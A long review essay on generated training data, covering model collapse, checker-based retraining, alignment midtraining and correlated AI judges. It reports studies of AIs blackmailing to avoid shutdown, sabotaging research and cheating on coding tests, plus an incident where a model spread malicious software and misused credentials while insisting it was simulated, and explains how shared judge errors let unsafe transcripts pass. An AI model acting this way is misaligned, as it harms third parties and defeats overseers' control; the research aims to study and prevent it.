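Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some require the error to grow without limit, and some count any increase over the error from training on real data. Others concern the data, such as the loss of variety, the loss of rare cases, or examples that the real distribution would never produce. One concerns how quickly a model improves with more data.

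In one experiment, a face generator's error doubled by the fifth round of training and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic assumptions, especially that developers delete all earlier data, but that the threat to rare cases is real. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation paper, so this conclusion isn't neutral, but it fits the evidence from the face models, which kept major features such as gender but lost the glasses.

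### The position in 2026

Accumulation alone stops the error from growing, but adding real data can make it fall. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, return to the bell curve and assume that each new batch mixes real and generated samples that nobody can tell apart. All earlier data stay in the training set. They prove that the estimates converge to the true curve exactly when

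Σ (1 − αₜ) · wₜ = ∞,

where αₜ is the expected generated share of batch t and wₜ is the batch's share of all the data so far. Each term is the amount of fresh real information in that round. If batches are equal in size, wₜ falls roughly as 1/t, and the sum of 1/t is infinite. Any fixed share of real data is therefore enough, even 1%, and the share can shrink over time if it does so slowly.

But convergence can take impractically long. If generated samples make up less than half of each batch, the estimate of the mean improves at the normal rate, so halving its squared error takes about twice as much data. If they make up 90%, halving the error eventually takes about 32 times as much.

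The theorem also assumes that the model fits the right kind of curve and so makes no consistent errors. Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise, and *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that one approximation in that process is enough to make them drift away from the real distribution, even when every round of training includes fresh real images. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) likewise argues that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied.

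Rare cases can also degrade without any obvious sign. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly trained a model on pictures of clothing and accessories. Each round combined fresh real pictures with generated ones, some with added noise. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had pushed other items into the bag category while making real-looking bags less typical. A developer who counts recoveries from a slip in generated robot data could be misled in the same way if the count held steady while the recoveries became less realistic.

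When several models train on each other's output, the risk of collapse depends on which models learn from which. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents each model as a point, with arrows showing which models' output it trains on. A model collapses if it trains on the output of changing models that have no path back to a stable source, which can be real data or a model that no longer changes. The DreamGen robot learned from a fixed video model, so on this account it was not at risk of collapse, even if the videos contained errors. DreamGym, the website simulator, is more exposed because it uses its own earlier output.

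Complete collapse is therefore a fairly weak objection to generated data, at least for developers who keep their real recordings and add new ones. Consistent errors and the loss of rare behavior are stronger objections, since developers often want a generator to produce rare behavior.

### Repeated training with a checker

Developers can also check each batch, as in AlphaProof and STaR. The purity formula covers only a single batch, so it doesn't show the result of many rounds of checking.

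Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study this in linear regression. A model starts from real data, then trains only on generated examples that a checker accepts. The checker has its own estimate θ_c of the true rule θ\*, and accepts an answer y to a question x if it is close to the answer that θ_c would give:

|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c.

The constant r sets how lenient the checker is, and σ_c allows for noise. The model sees only whether an example passed.

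One round of checking reduces random error by discarding examples that reflect accidents of the original sample, but it also pulls the model towards the checker's mistakes. Training helps if the first effect is larger, which requires an accurate checker and enough accepted examples. Even with a perfect checker and unlimited examples, one round only partly corrects the model, because the examples still come from the old model.

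Over many rounds, the model converges to the checker's estimate. Yi and colleagues prove that after k rounds the model θ_k satisfies

E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ · E‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + noise,

where ρ is a constant below 1 and the noise vanishes if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. The true rule θ\* does not appear in the formula.

For example, suppose the right force for gripping a cup is 10 newtons, the checker scores 12 highest, and the robot starts at 4. If each round halves the distance to 12, the force goes from 4 to 8, 10, 11 and 11.5 newtons. It is right after two rounds, but each later round moves it further from 10. A developer who stopped after two rounds would conclude that the checker works very well, and only tests with real cups would show when to stop.

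If the checker is unbiased, repeated training keeps moving the model closer to the truth. If the checker is further from the truth than the original model, repeated training makes the model worse. A stricter checker speeds up either change but doesn't alter its direction.

Yi and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on 500 real images and used a checker trained on up to 60,000 real images to tell real digits from generated ones. In each of 40 rounds, they kept the most realistic 10% of generated images of each digit. The generator's score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, improved to 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without checking, quality got much worse, and weaker checkers made progress stop early or reverse.

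This is good evidence that a checker can use yes-or-no decisions to pass on what it has learned. But the strongest checker had seen 120 times as many real images as the generator, and training directly on those images still worked better. The method makes most sense when the checker's knowledge isn't available as training data, as with a person who can recognize a good grasp but can't demonstrate it on the robot.

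Checking can also reduce variety. Yi and colleagues selected images separately for each digit because otherwise the easiest digits would have dominated. They suspect that their checker still rejected too many unusual images. A checker that favors familiar robot grasps could likewise remove the new behavior developers wanted.

In their regression analysis, Sheen and Zhou give the checker more knowledge. It measures each answer's error against the truth and accepts the answer if the error is within a threshold δ, though it still returns only yes or no. If δ is small enough, the error inherited from the original model shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round, and there is no bias for the model to converge to.

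Their results also show why a generator needs some randomness. Suppose a model consistently answers too low. If its answers vary, the accepted ones are mostly those that happened to come out higher, and training on them corrects the model. In full retraining, the inherited squared error is then multiplied by about (δ/σ)⁴, where σ is the amount of random variation and is larger than δ. If the answers hardly vary, a strict checker mostly accepts answers to questions that the model already answers well, and the model learns little. Too much randomness also does harm, because it adds noise to the training data.

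### What carries over to undemonstrated behavior

Most collapse theory measures how far a model has moved from an original distribution, but generating undemonstrated behavior means deliberately moving away from one. The pouring videos meet one of the eight definitions of collapse because the humanoid's pick-and-place recordings would never produce them. AlphaProof's proofs may look very different from human ones and still be valid. A rise in error on the original data is therefore not a reason to reject such behavior, although it may show that the learner is forgetting old skills. A loss of variety may also be harmless if it mostly removes clumsy attempts.

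Finite sampling can also eliminate rare behaviors that a model discovered itself. If a new way to open a jar appears in 1% of a generator's trajectories, the next round of training can lose it as easily as a rare recorded behavior. Developers should keep successful discoveries in the training set and not rely on the latest model to produce them again.

The guarantees about real data only partly apply to behavior that no one has demonstrated. Internet video of people pouring drinks is real data about pouring, so keeping it in the generator's training set should help preserve that knowledge. But for behavior that nobody has recorded, the share of fresh real data is zero, however many recordings of other behavior are added. In the bell-curve model, accumulating data keeps the expected squared error of the mean below twice its first-round value, even without fresh real data. For undemonstrated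 behavior, however, the first round is the generator's guess, and keeping old output would presumably hold later rounds near that guess, whether it was good or bad.

Convergence to the checker probably matters more for undemonstrated behavior than for recorded behavior, because there are no recordings to correct the learner. Developers want this convergence if the checker is a proof checker. But if the checker is a model that scores slightly too hard grips highest, repeated training will teach the robot to grip too hard. The theorems cover linear regression, so the exact rates won't apply to robots or language agents, but the digit experiment suggests that the general pattern extends beyond linear regression.

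Researchers could test this by removing every example of one behavior, such as pouring, from the training data of both the generator and the learner. They would then run ten rounds in which each learner's output trains the next generator. One group of models would replace its data each round, a second would keep all of its data, a third would also use a checker with a known bias, and a fourth would add a few real attempts at pouring each round. After every round, researchers would test the models on a real robot and measure success, the number of different methods and how often the robot recovers from slips.

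If the group that only kept its data continued to improve, the optimists would be right that a good generator can build on its own output. If the checked group improved and then drifted towards the checker's bias, the regression theorems would be good predictors of what happens with robots. If only the group with real attempts kept improving, the sceptics would be right that new behavior needs new recordings.

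## Whether generated examples of safe behavior make language models safer

Safe behavior is harder to test than pouring water, because it matters most in situations that developers did not foresee. Nobody can list every way a language model might do harm while working on its own. Developers therefore have models write some examples of safe behavior, and hope that a model trained on them will also behave safely in situations the examples don't cover.

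Training language models on generated examples of safe behavior has worked better than a strict sceptic would expect, especially when the examples include reasons. But other training can cancel the effect, and the effect is weak for rules that no example shows.

### Generated documents and fictional dilemmas

A language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. It later learns to act as an assistant from example conversations and reinforcement learning. In *synthetic document finetuning*, developers train the model further on generated articles, stories and similar texts instead of dialogues. They usually do this between the two stages, so many researchers call it midtraining.

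*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic produces these texts. Claude proposes about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, divides them into several thousand subtypes and writes documents of each subtype. Another copy of Claude then reviews and rewrites each document. Many discuss Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. Others are stories about AIs that behave as the constitution recommends.

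Kutasov and colleagues used documents because they think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect of AIs, and many science fiction stories depict AIs that behave badly. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the theory, because the safety training was about an assistant called Claude. Stories in which AIs behave well might change what the model expects of AIs in general.

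Researchers test the trained models with fictional dilemmas, or honeypots. In the best-known one, an AI that handles a company's email discovers that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Nobody suggests blackmail, but the AI could threaten to reveal the affair to prevent the shutdown. In two others, it can sabotage a competitor's research or frame someone for a crime. The score is the percentage of runs in which the AI misbehaves.

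### Refusals with and without reasons

Anthropic first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on situations close to the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of dilemmas in which an assistant could reach its goal by unethical means, and a language model judge kept only the transcripts in which the assistant resisted, about 10,000. Training on these reduced the model's average rate of misconduct on the three test dilemmas only from 22% to 15%.

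Kutasov and colleagues then generated responses with an added instruction, which they removed before training. It told the assistant, for example, to think carefully about its role and to oppose deception. The assistant had resisted in the earlier transcripts too, but now it also discussed why the action would be wrong. In one earlier transcript, an agent that inspects ships spends most of its reasoning on a rival system's faults and dismisses sabotage in a sentence. In a new one, an agent explains that changing performance data would be falsification and plans to challenge the unfair measure openly. After training on the new transcripts, misconduct fell to about 3%.

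The best data looked much less like the test. In these transcripts, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one conversation, which involves nothing like blackmail, a user who protects a power grid from cyberattacks asks whether automated defenses should be allowed to disrupt more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a number, suggests automating only the steps that are easy to reverse, and asks what caused an earlier blackout.

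| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct in the three dilemmas |
|---|---|
| No additional data | 22% |
| Refusals, about 30 million tokens (word pieces) | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | 19% |

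In the final step of the process, Claude compares each response with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites it to fit better. Without this step, the advice was barely better than no additional data (last row).

The same model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote and rewrote the advice. So a model that misbehaved in 22% of the dilemmas could produce data that nearly stopped it from misbehaving, provided it was given the constitution. The generator needed a written standard and the ability to apply it to someone else's problem, but it did not need to behave well by default. This partly answers the sceptics' objection that a generator has no information about undemonstrated situations, since the constitution supplied some. The learner can therefore be only as good as the standard and the generator's interpretation of it.

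The results for simple checks are less encouraging. The judge that kept every refusal checked the action but not the reasoning, as an answer key would. Kutasov and colleagues also tried filtering with their preference model, which scores responses during reinforcement learning, but this worked even worse. They think the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at recognizing good behavior in these dilemmas.

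### Whether the improvement is real

Training on data similar to the test made the test score less informative. It reduced misconduct in the test dilemmas but did not improve results on held-out audits, in which an automated auditor looks for many other kinds of misbehavior. The model trained on advice did best on an older version of these audits, even though its dataset was the smallest. Anthropic saw the same problem in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like the test. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

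The advice data were not fully independent of the test either. The process that generated them started from a summary of the problem (an AI that takes extreme action to advance its own interests) and asked Claude for relevant principles. The experiment is good evidence that a lesson can carry over from advice to action, but weaker evidence about failures that developers haven't thought of, because here they knew which lesson the model needed.

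The documents and stories were less targeted, and the stories were not specifically about blackmail, but together they cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories show an AI having an ordinary but difficult conversation, such as setting a boundary or taking criticism calmly, and describe what it is thinking. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether this emphasis on psychological health matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would have the same effect.

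They also tested whether the benefit survives further training by putting four versions of a small Claude model through reinforcement learning. The three versions that had trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage over the fourth. But the reinforcement learning used tasks that teach a model to avoid harm, so it reinforced what the documents taught. Most reinforcement learning at AI companies rewards success at tasks such as coding, which may change a model's behavior in other ways.

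### Better answers on paper

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the theory about science fiction by training several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model from scratch, changing only the text about AI. In one version, about 1% of the training text was generated documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of which would help the AI keep or gain power.

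On questions that each had about 2,800 closely matching documents, the ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the good documents chose it 9% of the time. On questions with no matching documents, the rate still fell from 40% to 6%. Removing nearly all text about AI from the training data helped less, leaving rates of 31% on the first set of questions and 22% on the second. Adding examples of good conduct apparently teaches a model more than removing bad examples does.

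Part of the benefit survived ordinary assistant training. After this training, the two models chose the bad action 34% and 9% of the time when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. However, a small model choosing between two written options differs greatly from an agent with access to someone's email. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not test reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) compares three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that act well, another on 230,000 about AIs that act badly, and the third on neither set. All three then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning, partly through reinforcement learning, with no safety training.

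On the two-option questions, the copies finished in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than those Tice and colleagues had found. In more realistic tests, the order broke down:

- In conversations, the copies with good and bad documents scored about the same on all but two tests. Both did at least as well as the copy with neither.
- In agent tests, which look for secret rule-breaking and for cheating on impossible coding tasks, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly. The copy with good documents did best on two of these tests and worst on another.

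On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on text about badly behaved AIs did better than the copy trained on text about good ones. The researchers suggest that any text about misconduct makes the subject more prominent, so the model later learns good behavior faster. Tice and colleagues found something similarly surprising: after assistant training, their model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs misbehaved less than their ordinary model. If this explanation is right, some of the benefit of stories about well-behaved AIs may come from their subject rather than the conduct they show. Anthropic's experiments can't rule this out unless they include stories about AIs that behave badly.

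### Why the companies got different results

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discussions of a constitution, and stories about AIs that follow it | Scenarios in which an AI chooses a good or bad action |
| Amount | More than 300 million tokens | About 340 million tokens |
| Later training | General conversations, then tasks that teach the model to avoid harm | Mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training |
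| Main tests | Fictional dilemmas, questions about the constitution, automated audits | Two-option questions, conversations, agent tasks |

The amount of text was similar, so it probably doesn't explain why the two companies' results differ, but the tests explain part of the difference. Blackmail was one of the two exceptions among OpenAI's conversation tests, and the copy trained on good documents did best on it. The companies' results therefore agree on the one kind of test that both emphasize. Anthropic's three dilemmas are closely related, and OpenAI's wider range of tests may have revealed limits that Anthropic's did not.

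The documents also differ. Those by Tice and colleagues explain why the AI avoided the bad action, while Anthropic's describe a whole character, including how to weigh one value against another. Anthropic's documents are also about Claude in particular, so later assistant training can connect the character to the model itself.

Later training is probably the most important difference. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model on documents explaining the same preferences for certain cheeses. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a love of affordable things, and the other's to a love of America. Both copies then trained on identical conversations about cheese, which fit either explanation. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. The documents therefore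 determined which explanation each copy applied elsewhere.

Li and colleagues then used documents about self-preservation, which explain, for example, why fear of being shut down leads to bad judgement. The table shows misconduct by two open models in dilemmas like Anthropic's.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
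| Documents, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

Documents alone and conversations alone each did far worse than the two combined. OpenAI's experiment had documents but no conversations that showed good conduct, so a weak result was likely on this evidence. The result is still informative because a developer may hope that documents will protect a model when later training doesn't address safety, and OpenAI found that they mostly didn't.

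The advantage of documents can also disappear with enough examples. When trained on up to 80,000 conversations that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B hardly ever misbehaved, with or without documents. Perhaps documents mainly reduce the number of examples a model needs. The dilemmas may also have become too easy for the model to show any remaining difference.

In June 2026, a team at a third company, Google DeepMind, tried this method by training Gemini 3 Flash on generated documents and conversations that showed a list of good traits. The team tested the model in four ways that differed from the training data, including one in which it acts as a therapist for a client with delusions. Training on conversations improved the results on all four tests, and training on documents improved most of them, but the documents worked only after weeks of failed attempts. Early versions of the model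 could list the traits when asked but didn't act on them.

The team also found a fault that checking individual examples would not catch. To teach the model when to ask for clarification, they generated conversations in which it asked. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask all the time, even about "What is 1+1?". They now have a language model search whole batches of data for patterns that occur too often. This search can find only visible patterns, but generated text can also pass on traits that no reader would notice in it.

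### Rules that no example shows

Unlike these experiments, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) isolates rules that a model has read about but never seen anyone apply. It uses an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. Generated documents describe a charter with seven rules for choosing a crew fairly. The example conversations that followed showed the model applying five of the rules, and the other two appeared only in the documents.

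All the models learned the five rules perfectly, even without the documents. With the documents, the largest model followed the other two rules 53% of the time, up from 19%, while a model with 27 billion parameters improved only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the worked examples of these two rules, which appeared in some of the documents, with general descriptions. So a written description does teach behavior that no one has demonstrated, but not reliably.

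In a second invented setting, a new version of the Python programming language, the result was worse. As models trained on examples of four rules, they became less likely to follow four other rules that had only been described to them. The models seem to have learned from the examples that only the rules shown mattered.

A small number of contrary examples did even more damage. Baines and colleagues trained a model on the charter documents, then on 8,192 examples in which the fairest crew was also the cheapest. When tested on cases where the fairer crew cost more, the model chose it 90% of the time. They then repeated the training with 164 of the examples, or 2%, showing an AI that chose the cheaper crew over the fairer one. The rate fell to 13%, although the model had read 190 million tokens about the charter. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as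 before, so questioning it would not have revealed the change.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. The documents raised a model's rate of fair choices by 34 percentage points when it learned from examples, but by only 8 when it learned by trial and error without written reasoning. Letting the model reason first preserved more of the benefit, though it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheaper crew.

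The invented setting is simple, and the researchers ran most conditions only once. They also note that AI companies may have better methods than the public ones used in the study. Still, real training data surely contain some examples that conflict with a developer's principles, and 2% is a small share.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar gap between what a model says and what it learns. Models that learn to cheat on coding tests can start to misbehave in other ways, and telling them during training that cheating is acceptable prevents this. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by training a model on 56,000 generated documents that present such cheating as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model adopted this view and defended it in debates. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than a model not trained on the documents, with average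 misbehavior scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

Documents that connected cheating with particular ethical opinions did work as intended, since models that learned to cheat then adopted those opinions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily replace an old one, such as the link between cheating and being a bad character. If so, stories about good AIs may be less useful where pretraining on decades of science fiction has left a strong expectation, which is where Anthropic most wants to use them.

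### Rewarding good conduct directly

Another approach is to generate a situation and a standard for judging responses, but let the model being trained work out its own response. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with generated conversations. Each targets one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness or caution about risks, in one of 12 fields, and comes with criteria for a good response. In one, a warehouse director wants brighter lights on 620 robots within 50 minutes, before an important visit. A good response avoids rushing a software update to the whole fleet for a cosmetic gain.

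The model did better than one trained on the usual data on 44 of 53 tests from other sources, and its scores averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. The clearest evidence of transfer comes from a model whose special conversations were all about health. It improved on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects, and its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

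As with Anthropic's rewriting, the standard mattered more than the situations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests.

The model also improved on tests based on data from real users, though by less. It did better on 14 of these 16 tests, by an average of 3.6 points. Some of the change was extra caution, as the model refused 23.9% of requests on the safety tests, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% in everyday conversations, up from 1.5%. But when neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

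This is the strongest evidence so far that generated lessons about conduct carry over to unfamiliar situations. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's earlier result, because here reinforcement learning taught the lesson instead of working against it. As in the document experiments, though, language models scored many of the responses, so the trained model may learn what those models rate highly along with what is right.

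### Conduct on real systems

Fictional dilemmas measure what a model does in situations it may recognize as fiction. Some evidence about real harm emerged in the summer of 2026. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to it.

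In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model kept writing that everything was simulated, despite clear evidence that it was not. When Anthropic replayed the episode with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

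Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. The company later built a simulated version of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The rates for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were 31% and 33%. These figures may be too high, since the automated auditor was meant to provoke misconduct and the models correctly identified the situation as simulated.

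The incidents show that the training and audits as a whole were not enough, but nobody has traced them to generated documents or examples, and Anthropic found no single cause. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic had used their methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which came before the models in the incidents. There are no copies of those models without this training, so we can't tell from the incidents whether it helped, did nothing or made matters worse.

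Anthropic had some training tasks that were impossible by design, and it rewarded the model for accepting failure instead of working around the obstacle. It left these tasks out when training the released version of Mythos 5, partly because employees found that version more usable, but now considers this a mistake. A copy trained with a wider range of such tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The comparison is small, but it suggests that invented situations can teach a model restraint if they include the right kind of opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic recognized how much such situations mattered only after the incidents.

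Other cases suggest that accidental internet access wasn't the whole problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions even though its internet access was intentional. According to Anthropic's index of its alignment research, its researchers in July 2026 also described models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels for AI monitoring.

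### A replication that would decide

Kutasov and colleagues call for other companies to repeat their work. The most useful replication would combine the Anthropic and OpenAI designs, starting with the same pretrained models from at least two developers. Researchers would train some copies on constitution documents, some on the scenarios by Tice and colleagues, some on stories about badly behaved AIs and some on the same amount of unrelated text. Within each group, they would then give some copies no examples of good conduct, some plain refusals and some refusals with reasons. Every copy would then go through the same long reinforcement learning on coding and agent tasks, once with safety tasks and once without. Researchers would need several runs of each version to separate real effects from chance.

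Some principles in the constitution would appear in the documents but in none of the examples. Researchers would remove a few others from both the documents and the examples. After training, people who had not seen the training data would write the tests. The tests would include long tasks on real but isolated computers, where a harmful action has consequences that a program can detect.

If the models behaved well even on principles missing from both the documents and the examples, the optimists would be right that good conduct generalizes from generated text. If they behaved well only where the documents stated the principle, generated data would be a good way to teach a written standard, and its value would depend on how complete that standard is. If they needed examples of each principle, or if the benefit disappeared after reinforcement learning without safety tasks, the sceptics would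 be right about the situations that matter most, which are dangers developers haven't imagined and so can't write examples for.

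## Whether a generator's idea of safe behavior can be checked independently

Language models often write examples of safe behavior, choose which ones to keep and score the models that train on them. Suppose a language model writes transcripts in which an office assistant handles customer records. A second copy of the model discards any that look unsafe, a learner trains on the rest, and a third copy scores the learner. If the model doesn't treat sending a customer's medical details to a supplier as a privacy breach, it may write transcripts in which the assistant sends them. The second copy will keep those transcripts, and the third will give the learner a good score for doing the same. The score then shows only that the learner's behavior matches the model's idea of safe behavior, which may be wrong.

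Independent checks can catch a generator's mistakes about what is safe, but each check covers only some kinds of harm. They help least with behavior that is too dangerous to try and too novel for people to judge.

### One model in several roles

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,072 safety tests for language agents. People wrote seven scenarios for each of 16 kinds of risk, and GPT-5.4 expanded them into the full set. GPT-5.4 also built the simulated tools, wrote the messages that pressed the agent to break the rules, and was the main judge of whether the agent behaved safely. If GPT-5.4 doesn't recognize a kind of harm, it probably won't write a test for that harm or flag it when an agent causes it.

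Three other language models also judged the results, and most pairs of judges agreed on more than 85% of episodes. Individual people agreed with GPT-5.4 in only 78% of comparisons. The disagreement may not be due to errors by GPT-5.4, because two people who judged the same episode agreed only 80% of the time. But on episodes where both people agreed, GPT-5.4 gave a different verdict 15% of the time.

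Giving the judging to a different model may not help. Anthropic's preference model, for example, failed as a filter.

### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

A developer might add a second judge in the hope that it will catch what the first one misses. Suppose each judge misses a share m of unsafe transcripts, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss the same transcript is

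m² + ρ · m(1 − m).

The table assumes that each judge misses 10%.

| Correlation between misses | Unsafe transcripts that pass both judges | Number out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28 |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 45 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 (identical) | 10% | 100 |

Measured correlations are well above zero. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine language models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the answer key. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges,

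k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges. Nine judges with ρ = 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of extra judges with the same correlation could raise this above 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right only 91% of the time. People often disagreed about these sentences too, so some of the "errors" are matters of interpretation. But the nine models were also equivalent to only two independent judges when choosing the better of two chatbot responses, and their majority vote on that task was right 93% of the time.

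Using more varied judges helps a little. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten open models, with an average correlation of 0.21, are worth 3.5 independent judges. Pairs of judges that differed only in their training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. Choosing judges from different families or giving them different instructions did not remove the shared errors.

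Similar models also give each other better scores. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The subtraction matters because two accurate models will often agree by both being right. Two wrong answers count as agreement only if they are the same. A κ of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would.

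Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark 39 models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but the link remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version with known answers and the Llama model scored 51%.

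Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A pair of more capable judges can still let fewer unsafe transcripts through, even though the second judge catches a smaller share of what the first misses. If each judge's miss rate falls from 10% to 2% while the correlation between their misses rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the share of unsafe transcripts that pass both falls from 3.7% to 1.4%.

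A panel could also reject a generator's new behavior that is safer than anything the panel would have suggested. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrate more accurate ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, fewer than the best single model (90.5%). When models were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong answer.

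Some developers keep only the transcripts that their judges agree on, but disagreement can't reveal a shared error. Suppose judge i gives a transcript the score

true score + c + eᵢ,

where c is an error that all the judges share and eᵢ is that judge's own error. Subtracting one judge's score from another's cancels c, so the judges can agree perfectly however large c is. Averaging more scores shrinks the individual errors but leaves c unchanged. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this argument in a more general form. It also recommends measuring correlations on the outputs that a generator produces after training against the judges, since that training can steer it towards whatever they all overrate. Over many rounds, the learner may converge to the shared error, as it does with any biased checker.

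### Traits that no reader can see

Judges read the content of a transcript, but a generator may pass on traits that don't appear in the content. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) call this *subliminal learning*. They instructed a "teacher" model to have a trait such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers (845, 778, 982). They then trained a "student" model only on those numbers. When asked about its favorite animal, the student sometimes showed the same obsession.

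The effect also occurred with harmful traits. Students trained on numbers from a badly behaved teacher sometimes gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

The effect generally required the teacher and student to share a base model, meaning that both started from the same trained weights. Cloud and colleagues explain this mathematically. The teacher's trait is a small shift away from the shared weights. If the student starts from those weights, a small step of training on any of the teacher's outputs moves it in roughly the same direction, whatever the outputs are about. There is no reason to expect a student with different starting weights to move towards the trait.

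This matters for safety training because developers often use a model to write examples for related models, as Anthropic did with Claude. A generator with a hidden flaw could write thousands of transcripts that an honest human reader would approve, and still pass on the flaw. Using a generator with a different base model should prevent this, but it wouldn't stop judges from approving a transcript that openly shows bad conduct, which is the more ordinary mistake.

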